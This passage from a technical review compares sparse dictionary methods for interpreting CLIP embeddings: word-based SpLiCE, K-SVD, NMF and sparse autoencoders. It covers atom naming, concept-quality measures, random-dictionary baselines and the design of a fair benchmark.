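The other comparisons are less fair because the methods differ greatly in sparsity. SCoCCA's accuracy peaks with about half of its weights active, or roughly 250 concepts per image, while SpLiCE puts most of its weight on ten concepts. SpLiCE's reconstruction figures also conflict. The relative squared error is 0.35, but an average cosine similarity of 0.58 implies an error of at least 0.42. The two figures may come from different vectors, such as embeddings before and after subtracting the mean.

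### How well a label predicts activity

A good label should let someone predict where an atom will be active. Gu and colleagues tested this with 1,000 autoencoder atoms per benchmark and five pairs of new images for each atom. The images in each pair had similar embeddings but very different weights on the atom. GPT-5.6-Terra had to pick the image with the higher weight, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

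The model worked from a text label that it had written itself from the atom's top images, or from example images. In some tests it also saw interventions, which are pictures reconstructed after raising or lowering the atom's weight. These are the accuracies (in %) for SigLIP 2, the tested encoder most similar to CLIP:

| Evidence about the atom | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
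| Text label | 59.8 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 71.1 |
| Top images | 61.0 | 63.1 | 65.5 | 71.8 |
| Top images and interventions | 63.8 | 64.8 | 66.0 | 72.3 |
| Top images and images with low weights | 67.9 | 69.7 | 69.4 | 73.5 |
| All three kinds of image | 69.2 | 71.1 | 71.0 | 73.9 |

Labels did reasonably well on ImageNet's broad mix of objects but were only about 10 points better than guessing on birds and cars. Adding images with low weights helped most, because they show what the atom does not respond to. A label written from both high-weight and low-weight images might therefore be more accurate than one written from the top images alone.

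These atoms came from image patches, and the pairs were deliberately difficult, so the figures may not apply to CLIP's final embedding. Any such test should also include a random dictionary, because Rocchi and colleagues warn that one can get similar scores on automatic measures of interpretability.

### Naming K-SVD and NMF atoms

None of these procedures depends on how the dictionary was learned. Rocchi and colleagues describe Discover-then-Name as a concept bottleneck whose directions happen to come from an autoencoder, and Gong and colleagues say that other dictionary-learning methods would work in their pipeline. SLiCS already uses text embeddings to caption its groups of K-SVD atoms.

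Non-negative K-SVD learns its atoms from centred image embeddings, so the word embeddings should be centred as well. The main difficulty is near-duplicate atoms. Nearest-word naming gives them the same name, which makes the duplication visible, but one-to-one matching might assign "dog" to one and "puppy" to the other, implying a difference that doesn't exist. Merging duplicates before matching is safer.

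Atoms that point in opposite directions need separate names. CLIP doesn't place antonyms in opposite directions, so an atom's top images are a better guide to its name than the antonym of the opposite atom's name. With signed codes, as in DB-KSVD, a single atom may need two labels, one for images with positive weights and another for images with negative weights.

Semi-NMF atoms can be named in the same way as K-SVD atoms, but other versions of NMF need an extra step before anyone compares them with words:

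- If the data were split into positive and negative parts, subtract the second half of each atom from the first.
- If the data were shifted, remove each atom's component along the shift, or every atom will lean towards the same words.
- If the atoms come from an earlier layer, use top images, since the atoms don't share a space with text.

For convex NMF, a person or model can also describe the training images that contribute most to each atom's average.

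## Measured comparisons of accuracy and concept quality

Bhalla and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a learned dictionary outperforms a list of words. They used the same CLIP model (OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32), sparse coding objective and number of atoms for both, and changed only the atoms.

### Words, learned atoms and random atoms

All three kinds of dictionary had 15,000 atoms:

- The words were SpLiCE's usual list from LAION captions.
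- The learned atoms came from MSCOCO embeddings, with one dictionary for images and another for captions.
- The random atoms were directions drawn from a normal distribution in 512 dimensions and scaled to length 1.

Bhalla and colleagues learned the atoms with FISTA (fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm), which solves Lasso problems by gradient descent. After each gradient step, it subtracts a constant from the weights and replaces negative results with zero. In this test, they learned the atoms as well as the weights. Non-negative weights, signed atoms and a sparsity penalty make this a form of sparse semi-NMF, so the test also gives some evidence on how NMF compares with a word list.

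The best dictionary depended on the task:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Cosine reconstruction | Learned atoms do better than words, which are often no better than random atoms |
| Zero-shot accuracy | Words do best |
| Matching images and captions, with few active atoms | Words do best |
| Finding the image for a caption, with more than 30 active atoms | Atoms learned from images do slightly better than words |

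The matching tests used samples of 1,024 MSCOCO pairs and checked whether the right partner was among the closest 1, 5 or 10 results. The learned atoms start to outperform the words at about 30 active atoms, roughly where codes become too long to read comfortably.

A rough calculation shows why random atoms can reconstruct embeddings as well as words can. The cosine between a random direction and a given 512-dimensional embedding has a standard deviation of 1/√512, or 0.044. The best of 15,000 random atoms will have a cosine of about 0.175 with the embedding and capture about 3% of its squared length. If each further atom captures 3% of what remains, 20 atoms capture 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%, which gives a cosine of 0.68 between the reconstruction and the embedding. A cosine in this range is therefore no evidence that a large dictionary contains real concepts.

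The comparison was somewhat uneven because the word list draws on about 400 million captions, while MSCOCO has at most about 120,000 training photographs, or eight per learned atom. The zero-shot tests also included datasets unlike MSCOCO, such as CIFAR100, which has tiny pictures. Learned atoms might do better with more varied training data.

### Why words classify better than they reconstruct

Bhalla and colleagues think that CLIP embeddings contain both the meaning of a picture and non-semantic "noise", such as lighting and camera angle. If so, representing an embedding with words would lose the noise, which lowers the cosine similarity, but keep the information needed for classification.

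This is probably part of the explanation, but the words also miss some useful information. Adding ImageNet's class names to the list raised accuracy considerably, so the original words had lost information about species. Words can also capture some non-semantic information. SpLiCE described one picture as a "macro shot" and another as "blackandwhite bw".

Some of the shortfall may also arise because CLIP doesn't simply add concepts together. Bhalla and colleagues placed two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and tried to rebuild the collage's embedding from those of the two pictures. The best weighted sum reached an average cosine similarity of only about 0.76, even though the collage contained nothing else. For pairs of captions joined together, the average was 0.88.

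The words' accuracy may also be high because zero-shot classification favours a dictionary made of text. Suppose the dictionary contained only the class names and a code could use only one atom. Choosing the name closest to the image would then be the same as zero-shot classification, so the rebuilt vector would always be assigned the same class as the original embedding, however little it resembled that embedding.

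For example, CLIP chooses "dog" for the embedding (0.3, 0.2, 0.933) when the class names are "dog" = (1, 0, 0) and "cat" = (0, 1, 0). The table compares two ways to rebuild the embedding from one atom.

| Atom | Cosine with the image | Class chosen |
|---|---|---|
| The word "dog", (1, 0, 0) | 0.30 | Dog |
| A learned atom, (0.2, 0.25, 0.947) | 0.99 | Cat |

The learned atom is almost identical to the image but differs slightly in the two coordinates that determine the class. SpLiCE uses several words per image, from a list much longer than a list of class names, so its advantage is smaller than in this extreme case, but the same effect should still help it.

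The matching results only partly fit this explanation. Image-learned atoms did slightly better than words once codes were long enough, even though captions are also text, which should give words an advantage. Captions contain more detail than class names, so matching them may benefit more from a closer reconstruction.

Linear probes would be a better check, because they learn classes from labelled images without using the class names. Bhalla and colleagues say that the words also outperformed the other dictionaries on probing, which counts against the idea that text alone explains the result. However, they tabulate probe accuracies only for the words and the original CLIP embeddings. On CIFAR100, probes trained on SpLiCE codes scored 0.95 with an average of either 3 or 117 active words, compared with 0.97 for CLIP. Since the score was the same for such different code lengths, probing may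 also be insensitive to the quality of the dictionary.

### Five ways to measure concept quality

Reconstruction quality and accuracy don't show whether an atom means anything to a person. Researchers use several other measures for that, but each has limitations.

| Measure | What it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Match with captions | Whether active concepts resemble the words people used for the picture | True details that people left out |
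| Monosemanticity | Whether the pictures that activate an atom look alike | What the pictures have in common, and similar pictures that don't activate the atom |
| Automatic interpretability | Whether a written description predicts when an atom is active | Weak activity, and whether the model uses the atom |
| Match with annotations | Whether an atom is active when a labelled attribute is present | Concepts that nobody labelled |
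| User ratings | Whether people find an explanation relevant and informative | Whether the explanation is true of the model |

Bhalla and colleagues compared the active concepts with the caption's words using the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any item in either set to the nearest item in the other. One unusual word can therefore determine the score. If the caption says "dog" and "beach" and the code contains "dog", "sand" and "closeup", the distance probably depends on "closeup", even if the picture really is a close-up. The measure also suits word lists better than learned atoms, which need names before anyone can compare them with a caption.

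Parekh and colleagues used two scores of this general kind, CLIPScore and BERTScore, for their semi-NMF concepts. CLIPScore relies on CLIP, so using it to test names chosen by CLIP similarity would be circular. BERTScore avoids this problem by using a language model to compare the words with human captions.

Monosemanticity scores depend heavily on whether a paper reports the best atom or the average. Betti and colleagues trained an autoencoder on embeddings from SatCLIP, a model that turns map coordinates into vectors. On randomly chosen land locations, its best atom scored 0.42 for visual similarity, but the average was 0.13. The example atoms in a paper may therefore be much more monosemantic than a typical one.

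*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports automatic interpretability scores for neurons in language models. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron and then used the description to classify 20 new examples, half of which activated the neuron. Guessing would score 0.5. Neurons in the sparse model averaged 0.866, compared with 0.667 in an ordinary model of the same width.

These scores depend on which examples the test includes. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores on random pieces of text than on a mixture of random and strongly activating ones. The learned atoms still score higher than the baselines, especially in early layers.

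Researchers can use annotations to test concept weights across whole datasets as well as individual atoms. Bhalla and colleagues decomposed photographs of cars from 1991 to 2012 and found that the weights on "convertible" and "yellow" generally followed the true shares of such cars from year to year. This supports using the weights to track trends, but they have no natural scale and can't be read as percentages.

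User ratings, such as those in SpLiCE's study, mainly measure plausibility.

### Testing autoencoders against annotations

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested whether atoms match human labels and whether they respond when the labelled feature changes. They used 312 bird attributes from CUB and the 80 object categories of MSCOCO as labels. They trained four types of autoencoder on the final-layer class tokens of CLIP ViT-L/14 and a small DINOv2, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 atoms. All types except JumpReLU had k = 32.

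The first test ignores the size of the weights and records only whether an atom is active in each picture. It then compares this record with a label using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × (pictures with both) / (pictures where the atom is active + pictures with the label)

Suppose 100 pictures have the label "striped belly". An atom is active in 80 pictures, 60 of them with the label, so its F1 is 120/180, or 0.67. A second atom is active in 30 other pictures, 25 of them with the label. Together the two atoms are active in 110 pictures, 85 of them with the label, which raises F1 to 170/210, or 0.81.

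Klotz and colleagues therefore let up to three atoms represent one attribute. Their procedure, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, picks the atom that best matches the label, sets aside the labelled pictures it covers, and looks for another atom to match the rest. It stops early if a new atom doesn't improve the combined F1. Choosing atoms that complement each other matters a lot. For a Matryoshka autoencoder with 256 atoms on MSCOCO, combining the ten best individual atoms scored 0.08, while the matching procedure scored 0.34. Both scores are measured as gains over an untrained autoencoder, to account for the extra matches a larger dictionary finds by chance.

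The second test, TAPAScore (Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score), checks whether the matched atoms respond to the attribute itself. Klotz and colleagues used the image generator Flux2 to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a bird with a solid or a spotted breast. After checks, they kept 2,933 pairs based on CUB and 2,534 based on MSCOCO. For birds, the score is

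(average change in the atoms for the added attribute) − (average change in the atoms for the removed attribute)

If the "spotted" atoms switch on and the "solid" atoms switch off, the changes are +1 and −1, and the pair scores the maximum of 2. The MSCOCO pairs only remove objects, so their maximum is 1.

These were the results for CLIP as the dictionaries grew:

| Autoencoder | Best size for matching CUB labels | Response to edited birds | Response to removed objects |
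|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 512 | Rises and falls with the label match | Falls in the largest dictionaries |
| Matryoshka | 256 | Rises and falls with the label match | Best at 2,048, but lower overall than the other types |
| TopK | 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Falls in the largest dictionaries |
| JumpReLU | 4,096 | Roughly level | Falls only at 4,096 |

Klotz and colleagues conclude that moderate dictionary sizes are the most interpretable. The evidence from the bird dataset, CUB, is weaker than it looks, because about 6,000 training pictures are too few to train 4,096 atoms well. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka, the reconstruction error on new bird pictures rose as the dictionary grew, a sign of overfitting. The evidence from MSCOCO is more convincing, because reconstruction kept improving with dictionary size while the response to edits got worse. Even there, the limit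 of three atoms per concept may penalise large dictionaries, which can split a concept into more pieces.

In a TopK dictionary of 1,024 atoms, 16 to 32 active atoms gave the best compromise between the two tests, and matching got much worse with 64 or 128. Bhalla and colleagues recommend a similar number for SpLiCE, 10 to 30 active words.

Atoms that matched labels well did not always respond well to edits. The two scores rose together on birds, but on MSCOCO they were almost unrelated when several atoms could represent a concept. Individual cases suggest why. The atom that best matched "sports ball" was most active in tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. The atoms for "orange upperparts" responded to orange birds whether the colour was on the upperparts or the underparts.

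After the edits, atoms matched to attributes that were supposed to stay the same also switched on or off in 12% of cases for MSCOCO and 21% for birds. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but 21% seems substantial for a test of whether atoms respond selectively. Faulty edits may explain some of these changes, since reviewers rejected about 11% of a sample of bird pairs that had passed the automatic check.

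All the autoencoders matched labels much less well than linear classifiers trained on the original embeddings, so much of what CLIP represents about these attributes can't be recovered from one to three atoms. The study doesn't rank autoencoders against the other methods, but both tests need only a record of which atoms are active, so they would work equally well for SpLiCE, K-SVD or NMF.

### How well random baselines score

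Some popular measures don't distinguish a trained dictionary from a random one. Klotz and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. Average monosemanticity hardly changed, although its inventors designed it for single atoms rather than whole dictionaries. CKNNA, which measures whether neighbouring embeddings still have neighbouring codes, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones. FMS, which measures how well atoms predict labels, separated trained from random on MSCOCO but not on birds. Both of Klotz and colleagues' own tests separated trained from random, and TAPAScore fell to nearly zero for both random conditions.

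The dataset can matter as much as the measure. Rocchi and colleagues measured how well a linear model could predict labelled concepts from an autoencoder's codes. These are the R² values with trained and random weights:

| Encoder | CUB, trained | CUB, random | ImageNet, trained | ImageNet, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.957 | 0.850 | 0.709 | 0.318 |
| Vision transformer | 0.807 | 0.707 | 0.763 | 0.204 |
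| DINOv2 | 0.860 | 0.771 | 0.767 | 0.267 |

Even a random autoencoder achieves an R² of 0.85 on CUB. A random code can keep much of the information in an embedding, and a linear model can then recover a concept by combining many meaningless atoms. A high R² therefore doesn't show that any individual atom stands for a concept, only that the code as a whole contains the information.

Experiments on language models support the same conclusion. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests autoencoders whose encoder or dictionary stays fixed at its random starting values. Simple classifiers given five atoms from these autoencoders scored within 3% to 8% of those given five atoms from fully trained ones. An autoencoder whose atoms could move only slightly from their random starting values reconstructed the activations about as well as a trained ReLU autoencoder, judged by how well the language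 model predicted text using the reconstructions.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes, some with random weights. In many settings, the random models gave automatic interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of the trained models. One likely reason is that a random model still passes on information about its input. An atom that responds to a single word is easy to describe, even if the model has learned nothing about that word.

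Learned dictionaries can still outperform random ones, as trained autoencoders did by a large margin on ImageNet in the table above and on both of Klotz and colleagues' tests. But a high score means little unless a random dictionary scores much lower on the same measure.

### The four methods side by side

No published study seems to run K-SVD, NMF, a sparse autoencoder and Lasso coding over words on the same CLIP embeddings. *SCoCCA* tests SpLiCE, NMF, k-means, concept directions learned from labelled examples, and Varimax, which rotates principal components so that each image depends on fewer of them. It doesn't include K-SVD or an autoencoder. The Kempner Institute comparison includes semi-NMF and autoencoders but not word lists or K-SVD.

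The table below therefore combines results from separate experiments. The figures for words come from *SCoCCA* and from Peirone and colleagues, and those for K-SVD come from Valentin and colleagues. The autoencoder figures come from Zaigrajew and colleagues and from Pach and colleagues, and the semi-NMF reconstruction comes from Fel and colleagues. A dagger (†) marks results on vectors that don't come from CLIP.

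| | Lasso over words | K-SVD | Semi-NMF | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 15,000 fixed words | 4,096 learned atoms | 2,000 learned atoms | 6,144 learned atoms |
| Encoder | Convex optimisation | Matching pursuit | Optimisation with the atoms fixed | One learned layer |
| Active atoms | Usually 10–30 | 32 | About 200 | At most 64 |
| Reconstruction | Cosine of 0.58 | 82% of variance† | 67% of variance† | 83% of variance |
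| Task accuracy | 43% zero-shot on ImageNet (CLIP: 62%) | 89% when one atom predicts a class† | No comparable figure | Linear classifier keeps 93% of its predictions |
| Naming | Built in | Nearest word or top images | Nearest word or top images | Nearest word or top images |
| Training cost | None | 8 minutes for 2.6 million vectors at k = 20† | About 10 GB to store codes for 600,000 embeddings and 4,096 atoms | Up to about 410 million training vectors, counting repeats |
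| Cost of a new code | One optimisation | Up to k searches | One optimisation | One pass through the encoder |

The figures in each row are not directly comparable. For example, K-SVD's 82% and the autoencoder's 83% come from different image encoders, dictionary sizes and values of k, and K-SVD's codes included negative weights. The two figures for words also come from different experiments. The three task accuracies measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

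Direct comparisons of two methods are more informative, but they don't cover every pair. On DINOv2, DB-KSVD reconstructed slightly better than an autoencoder when both used matching pursuit, and autoencoders reconstructed much better than semi-NMF. On CLIP, SLiCS beat SpLiCE at searching for images, but SLiCS used labels.

Betti and colleagues applied both SpLiCE and an autoencoder to the same embeddings of map locations, although they scored the two differently. The square of a cosine gives the share of an embedding's squared length that a correctly scaled reconstruction explains, which allows a rough comparison. The results for random land locations were:

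| Embeddings | Autoencoder, about 20 active atoms: variance explained | SpLiCE, 8 or 9 active words: cosine | SpLiCE: cosine squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoCLIP | 52% | 0.435 | 19% |
| SatCLIP | 96% | 0.360 | 13% |

The autoencoder reconstructed the embeddings far better, even though its dictionary had no more atoms than the embedding had dimensions. But it used about twice as many active atoms, and its dictionary had been learned from the same kind of location embedding. SatCLIP also relied on a text encoder that Betti and colleagues had fine-tuned to match it. The gap between the methods was smaller for GeoCLIP, which already shares a space with CLIP's text embeddings.

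### Designing a fair test

Comparing SpLiCE with an autoencoder changes two things at once, the dictionary and the way of computing codes. Let R stand for any score, such as cosine reconstruction. The difference between the methods is then

R(learned, feedforward) − R(words, iterative) = [R(learned, iterative) − R(words, iterative)] − [R(learned, iterative) − R(learned, feedforward)]

The first bracket is the benefit of learning the atoms, and the second is the loss from using a fast encoder. An autoencoder could lose to SpLiCE despite having better atoms if its encoder were poor enough. To separate the two effects, every dictionary needs to be tested with both kinds of encoder. Existing work provides examples of most combinations, but not under the same conditions:

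| Dictionary | Iterative encoder | Feedforward encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Words | SpLiCE | GRACE is the closest example |
| Learned atoms | K-SVD, semi-NMF | Sparse autoencoder |
| Random atoms | Bhalla and colleagues' random dictionary | Autoencoder with a fixed random dictionary |

A fair test would start with one set of centred CLIP image embeddings, split into training and test images. The word list, K-SVD, semi-NMF, autoencoder and random dictionaries would all have the same number of atoms, say 4,096. The words could come from captions of the training images, so that the list doesn't benefit from a much larger dataset. MSCOCO words did about as well as LAION words on CIFAR100, so this restriction may make little difference.

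The iterative encoder would be non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit, which can use the same values of k for every dictionary, such as 8, 16 and 32, and doesn't shrink the weights. SpLiCE's own Lasso could also be run, with its active weights refitted, to check whether the greedy search favours some dictionaries. The feedforward encoder would be a single layer, trained with each dictionary frozen to produce codes with the same k. The autoencoder should also be tested with its original encoder, since it learned that encoder and its dictionary together.

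The test needs several scores because a better reconstruction may not bring better concepts. In Rocchi and colleagues' experiments on CUB, autoencoders with a matching-pursuit encoder had the lowest R² of six types on all three image encoders. They also had the lowest average alignment between atoms and labelled concepts. A useful set of scores would be:

- Cosine reconstruction, to measure how much of the embedding survives.
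- Zero-shot accuracy, plus accuracy when each class is represented by the mean embedding of its training images. The second version removes the advantage that text atoms get from text classes.
- A classifier trained on the residual. If it can recognise dog breeds from what the words leave out, that part of the embedding isn't just noise.
- Klotz and colleagues' label matching and edited pictures, with the score of the random dictionary subtracted.
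- Stability across several training runs, for the dictionaries that are learned.

Names need a separate blind test, in which people or a multimodal model see an atom's name and a mix of pictures with high, low and zero weights on that atom, then predict which pictures activate it. The word atoms should go through the same test. Even a clear name like "dog" can fail it, because SpLiCE may give the word no weight in a picture of a dog if "puppy" has already accounted for the animal.
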